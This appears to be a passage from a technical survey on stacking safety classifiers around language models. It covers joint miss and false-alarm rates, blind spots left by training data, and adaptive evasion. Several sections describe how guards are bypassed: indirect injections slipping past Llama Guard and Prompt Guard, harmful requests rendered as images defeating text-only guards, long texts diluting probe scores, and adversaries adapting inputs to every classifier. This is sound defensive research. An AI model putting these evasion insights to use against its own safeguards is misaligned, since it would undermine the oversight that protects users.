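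Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three simple classifiers to distinguish benign from malignant breast tumours, with each classifier using a different subset of ten tumour measurements. They correlated ten measures of team diversity with how much a team's majority vote improved on its best member, and no correlation exceeded 0.38. They concluded that the diversity measures had no useful predictive value in this experiment, but the improvements were small, which makes any relationship hard to detect. In an earlier study of ten diversity measures, Shipp and Kuncheva found that only the double-fault measure and a measure of how unevenly difficulty is distributed tracked majority-vote accuracy reasonably well. They did not find this surprising, because both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy.

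These results are for majority votes, and the combination rule matters a great deal. In one of Kuncheva and Whitaker's constructed examples, three classifiers with slightly negatively correlated errors each label 18 of 30 objects correctly. A majority vote labels only 17 correctly, fewer than any classifier alone, even though at least one of the three is right on every object. If the 30 objects were malicious prompts, a majority vote would miss 13 of them, while a veto rule, which blocks a prompt if any classifier flags it, would miss none.

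A builder who uses a veto rule therefore has little need for a general diversity score. The builder only needs to run the candidate classifiers on the same labelled malicious inputs and count the joint misses, then count the combination's false alarms on benign inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini warn against simply choosing the two classifiers with the best individual results. Take an invented case in which half of the malicious inputs are jailbreaks and half are injections. A team already has classifier A and can add either B or C:

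| | Misses jailbreaks | Misses injections | Average miss rate | Joint miss rate with A | Highest possible joint miss rate with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 18% | 10% | – | – |
| B | 4% | 20% | 12% | 1.8% | 10% |
| C | 35% | 5% | 20% | 0.8% | 3.5% |

The joint miss rates assume independence within each kind of attack. C is the worse classifier on its own but the better partner for A, because it is strong where A is weak. The last column drops the independence assumption and uses a bound that Littlewood and Strigini derive:

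joint miss rate ≤ sum over categories of (share of the category) × (the lower of the two miss rates in it)

In the worst case, B adds nothing to A, while C still reduces A's misses by almost two-thirds. Littlewood and Strigini call this way of choosing "tailored diversity". Developers who only keep their teams and methods separate can reasonably aim for independent misses at best. With tailoring, the misses can in principle be negatively correlated, so one classifier tends to catch what the other misses.

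### Coverage of each category

A stack of category-specific classifiers is an attempt at tailored diversity. Suppose that a service adds three specialists in turn, for weapons, self-harm and fraud. Each catches 95% of its own category and 30% of any other malicious input, and their misses within a category are independent. The stack's coverage then grows as follows:

| Specialists in the stack | Weapons | Self-harm | Fraud | A category with no specialist |
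|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 95% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Weapons, self-harm | 96.5% | 96.5% | 51% | 51% |
| Weapons, self-harm, fraud | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 65.7% |

In the bottom row, a weapons prompt passes only if the weapons specialist and the other two all miss it, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0245. A prompt from a category with no specialist passes with probability 0.70³ = 0.343.

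The independence assumption has little effect on the estimates for the covered categories, because each category's own specialist catches 95% of its prompts and the others can add at most 5 points. It makes the estimate much less reliable for the uncovered category, where coverage is lowest. If all three specialists flag the same 30% of those prompts, perhaps the ones with the most alarming vocabulary, coverage is 30% instead of the 65.7% estimated under independence.

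An operator who tests the stack on past traffic could easily overlook this weakness. If 98% of last year's malicious prompts belonged to the three covered categories, the average coverage is 0.98 × 97.6% + 0.02 × 65.7%, or 96.9%. But the stack misses 34.3% of malicious prompts in the uncovered category, 11 times the average miss rate of 3.1%. If many more people send such prompts, or if one person learns which category is uncovered and exploits it, average coverage falls even though the classifiers have not changed.

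Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is the proper way to express uncertainty even about deliberate attacks, because a defender still doesn't know which attack will come next. But attackers control the mix of attacks, which changes the weights in the average, so Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detection separately for each category of attack. They complained in 2004 that the few published tests of intrusion detectors often gave only an average.

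The average can also lead an operator to spend money in the wrong place. Adding a specialist for the fourth category would raise average coverage only from 96.9% to 98.3%, which may not seem worth the expense, but it would raise coverage of that category, the weakest, from 65.7% to 98.3%. The average is still a fair estimate of coverage for users who ask for harmful content without trying to get around the guardrails, as long as next year's requests resemble last year's.

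### False alarms accumulate

Each additional veto also gives benign inputs another chance of being blocked. If ten classifiers each have a false alarm rate of 1%, and their false alarms are independent, the stack flags

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

of benign inputs. A person who sends 20 harmless prompts in a day would then have an 87% chance of at least one refusal. With 55 classifiers, as many as Shah and colleagues had categories, the stack would flag 42% of benign inputs.

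Independent errors are desirable for misses but nearly the worst case for false alarms. If ten classifiers each had a 1% false alarm rate and all flagged the same benign inputs, the combined rate would stay at 1%. The ideal classifier to add would miss different malicious inputs from the existing ones but raise false alarms on the same benign inputs. Such a classifier may be hard to find, because whatever makes two classifiers differ on malicious text is likely to make them differ on benign text too.

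To keep the total false alarm rate at 1%, an operator would have to raise the ten classifiers' thresholds until each had a rate of about 0.1%, and every classifier would then miss more. A fair test therefore compares the stack with a single classifier whose threshold is low enough to give the same total false alarm rate. If the rates aren't matched, almost any addition seems to help, because even flagging a random 10% of everything would remove a tenth of the misses.

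Adding up separately measured rates may also underestimate the combined rate. For the seven-safeguard stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, this method gave a false refusal rate of 0.60, but the assembled stack's measured rate was 0.83.

As in the self-harm example, most flags are false alarms when malicious prompts are rare. If they make up a share π of the traffic, the miss rate is m and the false alarm rate is f, then precision is

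π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f)

If one prompt in 1,000 is malicious, a detector with BAGEL's original error rates (a 9.5% miss rate and a 6.6% false alarm rate) would flag 905 of the 1,000 malicious prompts in a million, along with about 65,900 benign ones. Only about 1.4% of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct with the same miss rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

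A second classifier can make this better or worse, depending on its role. It can have a veto, or it can serve as confirmation, so that the system blocks an input only if both classifiers flag it. With a second, independent classifier that has the same error rates, the results would be:

| | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 9.5% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
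| Two, either can block | 0.9% | 12.8% | 0.8% |
| Two, both must agree | 18.1% | 0.4% | 16% |

The veto misses a tenth as many malicious prompts but wrongly blocks almost twice as many benign ones. Requiring agreement removes most of the false alarms but nearly doubles the misses. Both rows overstate the change because real classifiers would have correlated errors. A 12.8% false alarm rate would be far too high for a service that refuses every flagged prompt, but it might be acceptable if a flag only sends the prompt to a slower, more accurate check.

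### How often guardrails block harmless requests

Measured false alarm rates range from zero to more than 50%, and much of the variation comes from the test prompts. Two evaluations used the same two sources, 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 harmless requests from OR-Bench that look harmful. In one of them, *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard blocked 33 of these 1,805 prompts, or 1.8%. GradSafe blocked three and JBShield blocked one. Both are detectors that use the main model's internal computations, and both stopped fewer attacks than Llama Guard.

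Wang and colleagues found much higher rates for some other guardrails. One version of SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to check prompts, flagged 22.1% of the OR-Bench prompts. GradientCuff, another detector that uses the main model's computations, flagged 8.3% of the AlpacaEval instructions, which don't look suspicious. Both were among the better defences against several of the attacks.

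The false alarm rate also depended on when the check ran. On OR-Bench, WildGuard, a guard model, had a false alarm rate above 10% when it examined only the prompt, but below 5% when it examined the prompt and the answer together. A harmless answer is good evidence that an alarming question was harmless too. If an operator has room for one more check, an output check may therefore raise fewer false alarms for benign users than another input check.

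Specialised traffic can raise the rate again. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical queries, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of benign clinical ones, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. Even when a block was correct, the user received a stock refusal instead of the main model's own response, which could have explained the refusal in a way suited to the patient's or clinician's question.

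ShieldGemma performed quite differently in other tests. In Hassan and colleagues' comparison, it missed most malicious prompts but raised few false alarms. In *TRACE*, the ShieldGemma models had false alarm rates far above their miss rates. The tests may have used different model sizes and thresholds, but an operator could not have predicted any one of these results from the other two. An operator can get a dependable false alarm rate for a new classifier only by measuring it on the service's own traffic.

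A general judge can add an especially large number of false alarms. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) tested guards on groups of language models that debate the answers to benchmark questions. A language model acting as judge blocked between 17% and 54% of the harmless debates, depending on the benchmark. On programming problems it blocked 51%, which lowered the system's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points. Qwen3Guard, a trained guard model, blocked none on any of the six benchmarks. This shows that the judge's false alarms were avoidable, but it doesn't by itself show that Qwen3Guard is accurate, because a guard that never flagged anything would get the same result.

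### Delay and computing

The delay from another classifier depends on whether the classifiers run in sequence or in parallel. If five classifiers take 95 milliseconds each, they add 475 milliseconds in sequence and about 95 in parallel. The computation is the same in both cases. Stopping at the first flag saves little, because almost all prompts are benign and a benign prompt has to pass every classifier.

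The figure of 95 milliseconds comes from *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which compares models for a guardrail on a commercial AI agent. The fastest model took 81 milliseconds and let through only 18% of targeted malicious requests, but it approved just 49% to 67% of benign ones. The developers chose a model that took 14 milliseconds longer and approved 99% to 100% of benign requests. When the difference in speed is this small, a slower classifier can be a much better choice than a faster one that blocks legitimate requests.

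Most of the guardrails that Wang and colleagues tested added no more than half a second to an ordinary request. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, was among the slowest and needed the most memory. But when used to check inputs, it had the lowest average breach rate, 13.5%, compared with 23.7% for the unprotected model. No guardrail was best on protection, delay, memory and false alarms together.

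Wang and colleagues also found that the same detector adds more delay when it runs after the main model than before it, because an output check has to wait for the answer. But output checks raise fewer false alarms, so an operator has to choose between a faster response and fewer mistaken refusals.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) recommends using cheaper filters routinely and reserving o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for critical cases where accuracy is worth the extra expense. Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service were both cheap enough for routine use, and Llama Guard was about 16 times as fast on 417 test conversations.

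## Where does the training data leave blind spots?

A blind spot is a kind of malicious input that a classifier lets through because the training data did not represent it. The classifier still scores such an input, and the score looks no different from any other. Most classifiers learn under the closed-set assumption that every input they receive will belong to one of the classes in the training data. Open-set recognition is the harder task of classifying inputs from known classes while also recognising those that belong to none of them.

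### Scores far from the training examples

A linear probe, like those of Shah and colleagues, shows the problem most simply. For a text with features x, it computes

score = σ(w·x + b)

where w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ converts the sum to a score. The score depends on which side of the decision boundary the text lies and how far from the boundary it is. Nothing in the formula measures how far the text is from the training examples.

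A hypothetical probe has two features. In its training data, the first feature was about 1 for malicious prompts and 0 for benign ones, while the second was always close to 0. The probe learned a weight of 4 for the first feature, a weight of 0 for the second, and a bias of b = −2. A typical malicious prompt scores 0.88 and a typical benign one 0.12. A new kind of malicious prompt with feature values of 0 and 10 also scores 0.12, although no training example was close to it. A low score can therefore mean that a text resembles the benign examples or that it resembles nothing in the training data. Under a veto rule, a text still passes if ten probes all give it low scores because it resembles nothing in their training data.

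Classifiers can also misjudge inputs that fall between familiar examples. Kezins (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three toxicity classifiers, drew boxes around their internal representations of known harmful prompts, and used a solver to look for points inside the boxes that a classifier would label harmless. The solver found such points in every box for all three classifiers, so their high test scores did not rule out these errors. Some of the points may not correspond to any text a person could write, so the result does not show how many real prompts the classifiers would miss.

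Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, tested whether models can detect that harmful content fits no known category. They removed a random half of the harm categories from each model's list, then asked the model whether unsafe content fitted any that remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini tended to force the content into one of the remaining categories, and their F1 scores averaged 26 and 43 out of 100, respectively, over seven test sets. ProGuard, a seven-billion-parameter guard model trained with incomplete category lists, averaged 62.

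Even an F1 of 62 is weak, because a model that always answered "none of these" would score 67 if half of the test content belonged to the removed categories. The test was also easier than detecting a new kind of harm would be, because Yu and colleagues removed categories from the list but not from ProGuard's training data. But a guard can fail this test and still block unfamiliar content, because it flags the content even when it picks the wrong category.

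### A category nobody trained for

A more direct test is to remove a category from the training data and see whether the classifier still flags it. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) did this in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* with LEG, a small classifier that labels a prompt safe or unsafe and marks the words that led to that label. They trained one version on all of WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts, and another on the same collection without any examples of four randomly chosen topics.

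| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 with the topic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Three topics transferred almost perfectly. Islam and Surdeanu consider the F1 score of 62.2 for copyright still reasonable for an unseen topic, but it may correspond to a high miss rate. WildGuardMix gives topic labels only to unsafe prompts. If each topic's test therefore contained no benign prompts, precision was 100% and recall is F1 / (2 − F1). Under that assumption, the miss rate for copyright rose from 23% to 55% when the topic was unseen.

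The other topics may have transferred because the remaining data covered similar ones. When the disinformation topic was removed from WildGuardMix, a separate topic for misinformation that causes material harm stayed in the training set. A request that infringes copyright can look like any other request for a piece of text, so examples of violence or deception offer little help. Main models seem to have a similar weakness. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) left copyright out of a safety test because even fully safety-trained models did badly on it, and suggests the likely reason is a lack of good copyright examples in the training data. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared guard models and found large differences between risk categories. It also suggests that some risks are too rare in the models' training data.

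Training data can omit a type of attack as well as a subject. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's injection detector had a perfect F1 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and an F1 of zero on JBB-Behaviors, a set of prompts it had not seen. The paper attributes the perfect score to memorisation and the zero to a failure to generalise to later attacks. But JBB-Behaviors consists of direct harmful requests and benign counterparts, and Fomin found that the same detector flagged 0% of the direct harmful requests in his own collection. The detector probably failed because its developers had trained it to find injections, which these prompts did not contain.

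Gaps among the benign examples can cause misses too. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), one version of a guard was trained without ordinary conversation. Its only benign examples were safe requests that contained an alarming word, and it gave 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts a score near 1. To avoid flagging all of those prompts, the threshold had to be raised to 0.9995, which reduced recall to 0.40, or 0.18 on outside data. Adding ordinary prompts back to the training data restored the lost recall. An operator who sees only the misses might add more harmful examples, which would not have fixed this guard.

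### Content that falls between two categories

A prompt may show moderate signs of two harms without being a clear case of either. If two specialists each give it 0.4 and both thresholds are 0.5, it passes a veto rule, which checks each score separately. Training can make this worse if a team uses one category's malicious prompts as benign examples for a neighbouring specialist, because this trains that specialist to give low scores near the border. Rules like those of Kang and Li can add up weak evidence from two categories.

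Fomin's comparison of two production guards comes closest to measuring such a gap. Prompt Guard 2 screens mainly for the form of an attack, and Llama Guard screens for harmful subjects. The last column gives the highest possible coverage when either guard can block a prompt, assuming the two never catch the same prompt.

| Kind of input | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Highest possible together |
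|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information | 100% | 15.2% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 77.4% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 64.7% |

Llama Guard and Prompt Guard work well together where one of them has a clear speciality. Both are poor at catching indirect injections, which hide an instruction in an email, document or other material the model handles for a user. At least 35% of these injections get past both guards, and 46% would if the guards' misses were independent. The subject of an injection can be harmless, which leaves Llama Guard little to detect, and its form differs from that of the usual jailbreak. This evidence is imperfect because Prompt Guard is meant to catch injections, so some of the misses reflect poor performance within its category rather than a gap between the two guards' categories.

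### Familiar harm in an unfamiliar style or language

A classifier may detect a category reliably only when the text resembles its training examples. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested guards on instructions to robots, varying how openly each instruction revealed a harmful purpose. The guards flagged 92% to 98% of instructions that stated the harm outright. At two levels of implied harm, most guards flagged 2% or fewer, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 6% at one level and 33% at the other. None of the guards flagged the harmless control instructions. The guards clearly relied on explicit statements of harm, but unfamiliar phrasing may not fully explain the misses, because implied harm gives any judge less evidence.

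*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts, most of them less explicit. Every guard did worse on the new prompts, and Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. However, about 500 of the public prompts were benign, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guard that rarely flags anything would be more accurate on the public prompts for that reason alone.

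Young's overall figures make it possible to estimate the results for malicious prompts alone, if each guard did as well on the ten new benign prompts as on the others:

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Malicious prompts caught, public | Malicious prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
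| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop almost disappears, and the guard performed poorly on both sets. The three guards that did best on public prompts did lose most of their advantage, and Qwen3Guard fell from first of these five to fourth. Young suspects that public test prompts had leaked into the training data, but acknowledges that unfamiliar style could explain the drop equally well. Some of the new prompts could also come from someone with a legitimate purpose, so passing them wasn't always a clear mistake.

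There is less evidence about language. Young tested only English, and Islam and Surdeanu had too few prompts in other languages to draw a conclusion. *UniGuard* (2026) cautions that a guard may unfairly block people whose language or context differs from its training data, but does not measure this effect. An operator with users in several languages can't assume that miss or false alarm rates from an English benchmark apply to the other languages.

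### Requests in an image

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested three guards on 100 harmful requests, first as text and then as images of the same text, with no disguise in either case.

| Guard | Accepts images | Blocked as text | Blocked as images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | No | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 81 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Yes | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

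The two text-only guards also blocked none of 200 benign requests in image form. They gave every image the same verdict because they received no part of it. More training examples would not close this gap, which comes from the design of the stack rather than a failure to generalise.

The main model can hide such a gap by refusing requests that the guard misses. On one model, 91% of answers counted as refusals with a text-only guard and 100% with a multimodal one. The text-only guard produced none of those 91 refusals, while the multimodal guard produced 99 of the 100. An operator who counted only refusals would have seen little reason to replace the text-only guard. On Pixtral 12B, which answers many harmful requests, the breach rate for images was 60% without a guard, 59% and 61% with the text-only guards, and 2% with the multimodal guard.

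Classifiers that accept images can also perform poorly on them if their training data is mostly text. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the vision version of Llama Guard 3 and the newer Llama Guard 4 averaged an F1 of about 85 on text prompts but only 42 and 45 on prompts that combine text and images. ProGuard, trained on roughly equal amounts of text, images and combinations, reached 88 on the combined prompts. It had an advantage because its training data included material from the same collection as the test prompts, but GPT-4o-mini also reached 75.

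### Harm spread over a long text or several messages

Length alone can hide a harmful passage from probes that score every token (a word or piece of a word) and average the results. Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens contains a harmful request of 100 tokens. If the request scores 4 per token and the other tokens score −1 each, the average is −0.95, and a classifier that flags anything above 0 lets the text pass.

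*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports this effect in classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A simple averaging probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. The paper compares several remedies, including a probe that averages over short windows of text and uses the highest average.

| Classifier | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | Misses, attacks over several messages | False alarms, benign security conversations |
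|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Highest-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Most sensitive probe | 8.4% | 0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. When trained without long examples, it missed most long attacks. Training on long texts solved this but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The highest-window probe did nearly as well without any long examples, because a harmful passage stands out in its own window no matter how much text surrounds it.

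Neither remedy did much for conversations that begin harmlessly and become malicious over several messages. All of these probes were trained on such conversations, yet the first three still missed more than a quarter. Taking the highest score helps only if some passage looks harmful by itself. Prompting a larger model to judge the conversation halved the misses but raised more false alarms. The most sensitive probe missed almost nothing but flagged 70% of benign conversations about security. Judging by the percentages, this last test probably used only 61 conversations, so small differences in the final column mean little.

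### Learning the data set instead of the harm

Fomin's probes did worse on data sets withheld from training, perhaps because they had learned cues that identify the training data sets. Of his 17 data sets, 11 contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe can label those prompts correctly by identifying which data set they came from. The loss also occurred beyond the model he began with. Across four language models, AUC was between 8.0 and 16.5 points higher in ordinary tests than in tests on withheld data sets.

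To find the misleading cues, Fomin split the models' internal activity into simpler features and compared each feature's weight before and after withholding a data set. He called a feature a shortcut if withholding a data set could cut its weight by more than half. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts on one model and 22 on another. Deleting the 14 barely changed the probe's performance because other features made up for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the loss. When he instead removed the patterns that best identified the data sets, accuracy rose by 21 points on one withheld set and fell by 34 on another. Apparently some internal patterns carry information about both a prompt's source and its harmfulness.

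Islam and Surdeanu also tested LEG across data sets. These are the F1 scores of its largest version:

| Training data | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.6 | 87.7 | 61.7 |
| ToxicChat | 78.0 | 67.5 | 78.6 |

The scores are best compared within a column. Fewer than 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are unsafe, which lowers F1 for any classifier, so the drop from 87.7 to 61.7 along the middle row exaggerates the effect of unfamiliar data. On the same test set, training on a different collection lowered F1 by 6 to 20 points. The loss may be slightly understated for training on WildGuardMix and testing on AEGIS, since about a tenth of the AEGIS test prompts have a near-duplicate in WildGuardMix.

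LEG's false alarm rate also varied with its training data, even though the classifier design stayed the same. The version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 1.6% of benign prompts that contain alarming words, compared with 11.2% for the ToxicChat version and 22.0% for the AEGIS version. A single outside test can miss such differences, so *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses separate outside tests for jailbreaks, injections mixed with benign lookalikes, and injections without lookalikes.

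LEG's near-perfect transfer to three withheld topics need not contradict these losses, because that test withheld topics rather than whole data sets. When Islam and Surdeanu deleted violence from the training data, the test prompts still came from WildGuardMix, with the same sources and labelling rules. A classifier could have learned a fairly general idea of harm as it appears in that collection. Withholding a whole data set changes the style, sources and labelling rules together.

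Fomin's results also show that the general idea is real but patchy. His main probe caught 91% of the direct harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% in HarmBench, both of which were withheld data sets. HarmBench includes copyright violations, which may explain some of the difference. A good result on a withheld topic is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will handle the same topic from a new source. Withholding a whole data set is a better test for a deployed service, because its users don't write like the people who compiled the training data.

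### Classifiers with a common origin

Blind spots do the most damage when every classifier in a stack shares them. BAGEL's specialists all start from Prompt Guard 2, for example, and many guard models are trained on the same public datasets. In Young's test, 291 prompts, most of them jailbreaks, defeated at least seven of the ten guards. If nearly all of the 291 were malicious, they made up about 31% of the malicious prompts, whereas independent errors at the guards' measured rates would have produced at most 18%. Shared data may not explain the whole excess, because some prompts are harder than others.

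The base model alone can create a blind spot. Fomin used the same data and method to train probes on different language models, then tested them on a withheld set of injections aimed at AI agents. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of them, and the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Ten specialist classifiers built on the Qwen model might all have missed the same attacks, however carefully the categories were divided among them.

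Detectors built on the same base model do not always make the same errors, though. ProtectAI's and Deepset's injection detectors both started from the same small language model and were trained on collections of injections. On Fomin's data, ProtectAI's detector caught 8% of indirect injections and raised false alarms on 4.2% of benign prompts. Deepset's flagged 99.8% of malicious prompts but also 82.4% of benign ones. Their different training examples and thresholds evidently mattered more than their common base. Combining them would still be little use, because under a veto rule the stack would raise all of Deepset's false alarms.

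## What happens when someone adapts inputs to the whole stack?

Most of the miss rates so far come from fixed collections of prompts. They measure how often malicious inputs happen to get past every classifier. An adaptive adversary changes inputs in response to the defence, deliberately searching for ones that every classifier misses, so even a joint miss rate of 1% may be too high. Protection against such an adversary depends on how much an input has to change before every classifier passes it, and whether the changed input still makes the same request.

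### A point that passes both classifiers

Suppose classifiers A and B score inputs on the same two features, u and v, which each range from 0 to 1. A flags an input if 2u + v exceeds 1, and B flags it if u + 2v exceeds 1. The stack applies a veto rule.

| u | v | A: 2u + v | B: u + 2v | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | A flags it |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | B flags it |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Passes |

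How much B adds depends on where the inputs come from. If malicious inputs were spread evenly over all values of u and v, A alone would miss 25% of them and the two together would miss 16.7%, so B would catch a third of A's misses. B adds much less against an adversary who starts with an input at (0.6, 0.6) and changes it until it passes. The nearest point that passes A is 0.358 away, and the nearest point that passes both is 0.377 away. Adding B makes the necessary change only 5% larger, because a change that lowers one score also lowers the other. The 55 nearly parallel probes that Shah and colleagues trained would have the same weakness to a greater degree.

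A stack is harder to evade when its classifiers use separate features. If one classifier flagged any input with u above 1/3 and another flagged any with v above 1/3, an input at (0.6, 0.6) would need a change of 0.267 to pass one of them and 0.377, or 41% more, to pass both. An adversary could still do this, because they can change both features.

Now add a classifier C that uses a third feature, w, which depends only on what the adversary requests. Any request for a certain harmful thing has w = 1, however the adversary words it, and C flags inputs with w above 0.5. C still flags the input at (0.3, 0.3), and the adversary can get past C only by requesting something else. A classifier therefore helps most against an adaptive adversary if it depends on a feature the adversary can't change without changing what they request.

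*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) applies this idea to the detection of malicious files. It calls a feature "conserved" if changing that feature alone would stop the file from doing its harm. All three classifiers it examined had such features, but standard statistical methods for selecting features did not find them. The features that best predict malice in training data often reflect only attackers' habits, such as whether they name an author in a PDF file, and are easy to change.

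The same problem probably affects prompt classifiers. An adversary can reword a request, changing much of its vocabulary while keeping its meaning, but a classifier trained on examples learns whatever separates those examples, as Fomin's tests on unfamiliar data sets showed. Any real classifier has to estimate w from the text, and an adaptive adversary can look for texts on which the estimate is wrong.

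### Counting the features that must change

*Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) proposes a way to measure how well an arrangement of classifiers withstands adapted inputs. The measure, called "hardness of evasion", is the smallest number of features that would have to change for a malicious input to pass, averaged over all malicious inputs. It assumes a worst-case adversary who knows every feature and can change any of them.

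Under a veto rule, the adversary has to get past every classifier that flags the input. If the classifiers use separate features, the changes needed to evade each one add up. Biggio and colleagues tested this with SpamAssassin, an email filter that combines several hundred yes-or-no rules. They compared one classifier that used all 549 relevant features with arrangements that split those features among three or ten classifiers. They tested each arrangement on 55,419 emails.

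| Arrangement | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Features that must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 3.6% | 0.61% | 1.37 |
| Three classifiers, veto rule | 5.2% | 0.62% | 3.01 |
| Ten classifiers, veto rule | 5.7% | 0.97% | 3.25 |

Dividing the features among three classifiers more than doubled the number of changes a spammer would need to make. It also raised the miss rate on ordinary spam, because each classifier had less information. Going from three to ten classifiers increased the number of changes needed by only a quarter of a feature and raised the false alarm rate by more than half.

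The single classifier was probably easy to evade because it relied on a few strong features. SpamAssassin includes a text classifier whose nine outputs are much more informative than the other rules. In the groups, the text classifier was a separate member, so the other members had to learn to detect spam without it.

If no feature dominates, dividing the features among classifiers may not help at all. Biggio and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which each of 300 features is present in 25% of malicious emails and 15% of legitimate ones. They report that groups of classifiers were harder to evade in this model too, but their formulas seem to imply the opposite. A single classifier that flags emails with at least 59 features has a false alarm rate of about 1.7%, and an attacker would have to remove 17 of the 75 features in a typical malicious email to evade it. Two classifiers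 with 150 features each would need thresholds of 34 to have the same combined false alarm rate. If the email's features were split 37 and 38 between them, the attacker would have to remove only nine, four from the first group and five from the second.

The lesson from the spam filter is therefore to avoid depending on a few features that an adversary can change, and adding classifiers is only one way to do that. *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2010) investigates another way, combining classifiers trained on random samples of the data or features so that the combined weights are more even. *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2015) adds classifiers that learn from a single class and reports better resistance to evasion in spam and malware detection. A classifier trained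 only on benign inputs can flag an input because it is unfamiliar, even if it doesn't resemble any known attack.

The numbers from these measurements don't apply to language model guardrails. A spam rule is either triggered or not, so changes are easy to count, but a prompt classifier has no comparable list of separate features. The only practical test for language models is to have an adaptive adversary try to get past the safeguards.

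### Seven safeguards and two adversaries

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran such a test in August 2026. They protected a main model with seven safeguards and had an adversary try to elicit 100 specific harmful behaviours that the model should refuse. The adversary knew which safeguard it faced and adapted to it. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran each attack three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard, and used a second, independent adversary as a check. The main adversary's results below come from attacks on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They chose it because they could not measure whether safeguards fail together on a model that hardly ever gives a harmful answer.

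The table gives breach rates against both adversaries. It also shows how many of 100 benign requests, written as counterparts to the harmful ones, were blocked by a safeguard or refused by the main model.

| Safeguard | How it works | Breach rate, main adversary | Breach rate, alternative adversary | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The main model alone | 0.74 | 0.22 | 8% |
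| Guard model | An eight-billion-parameter model classifies the prompt and the answer | 0.03 | 0.19 | 26% |
| Refusal prompt | Extra instructions make the main model readier to refuse | 0.75 | 0.07 | 39% |
| Perturbation vote | The main model answers several altered copies of the prompt, and the majority decides | 0.65 | 0.19 | 20% |
| Middle-layer probe | A linear probe classifies activity midway through the main model | 0.73 | 0.21 | 26% |
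| Early-layer probe | A linear probe classifies activity near the main model's input | 0.75 | 0.21 | 15% |
| Likelihood filter | A filter blocks text that is very improbable according to the main model | 0.72 | 0.24 | 8% |
| Anomaly filter | A simple statistic detects unusual text, without any model | 0.74 | 0.24 | 8% |

The guard model was the only safeguard that made a large difference against the main adversary. The perturbation vote helped a little, and the breach rates for the other five were statistically indistinguishable from the rate with no safeguard.

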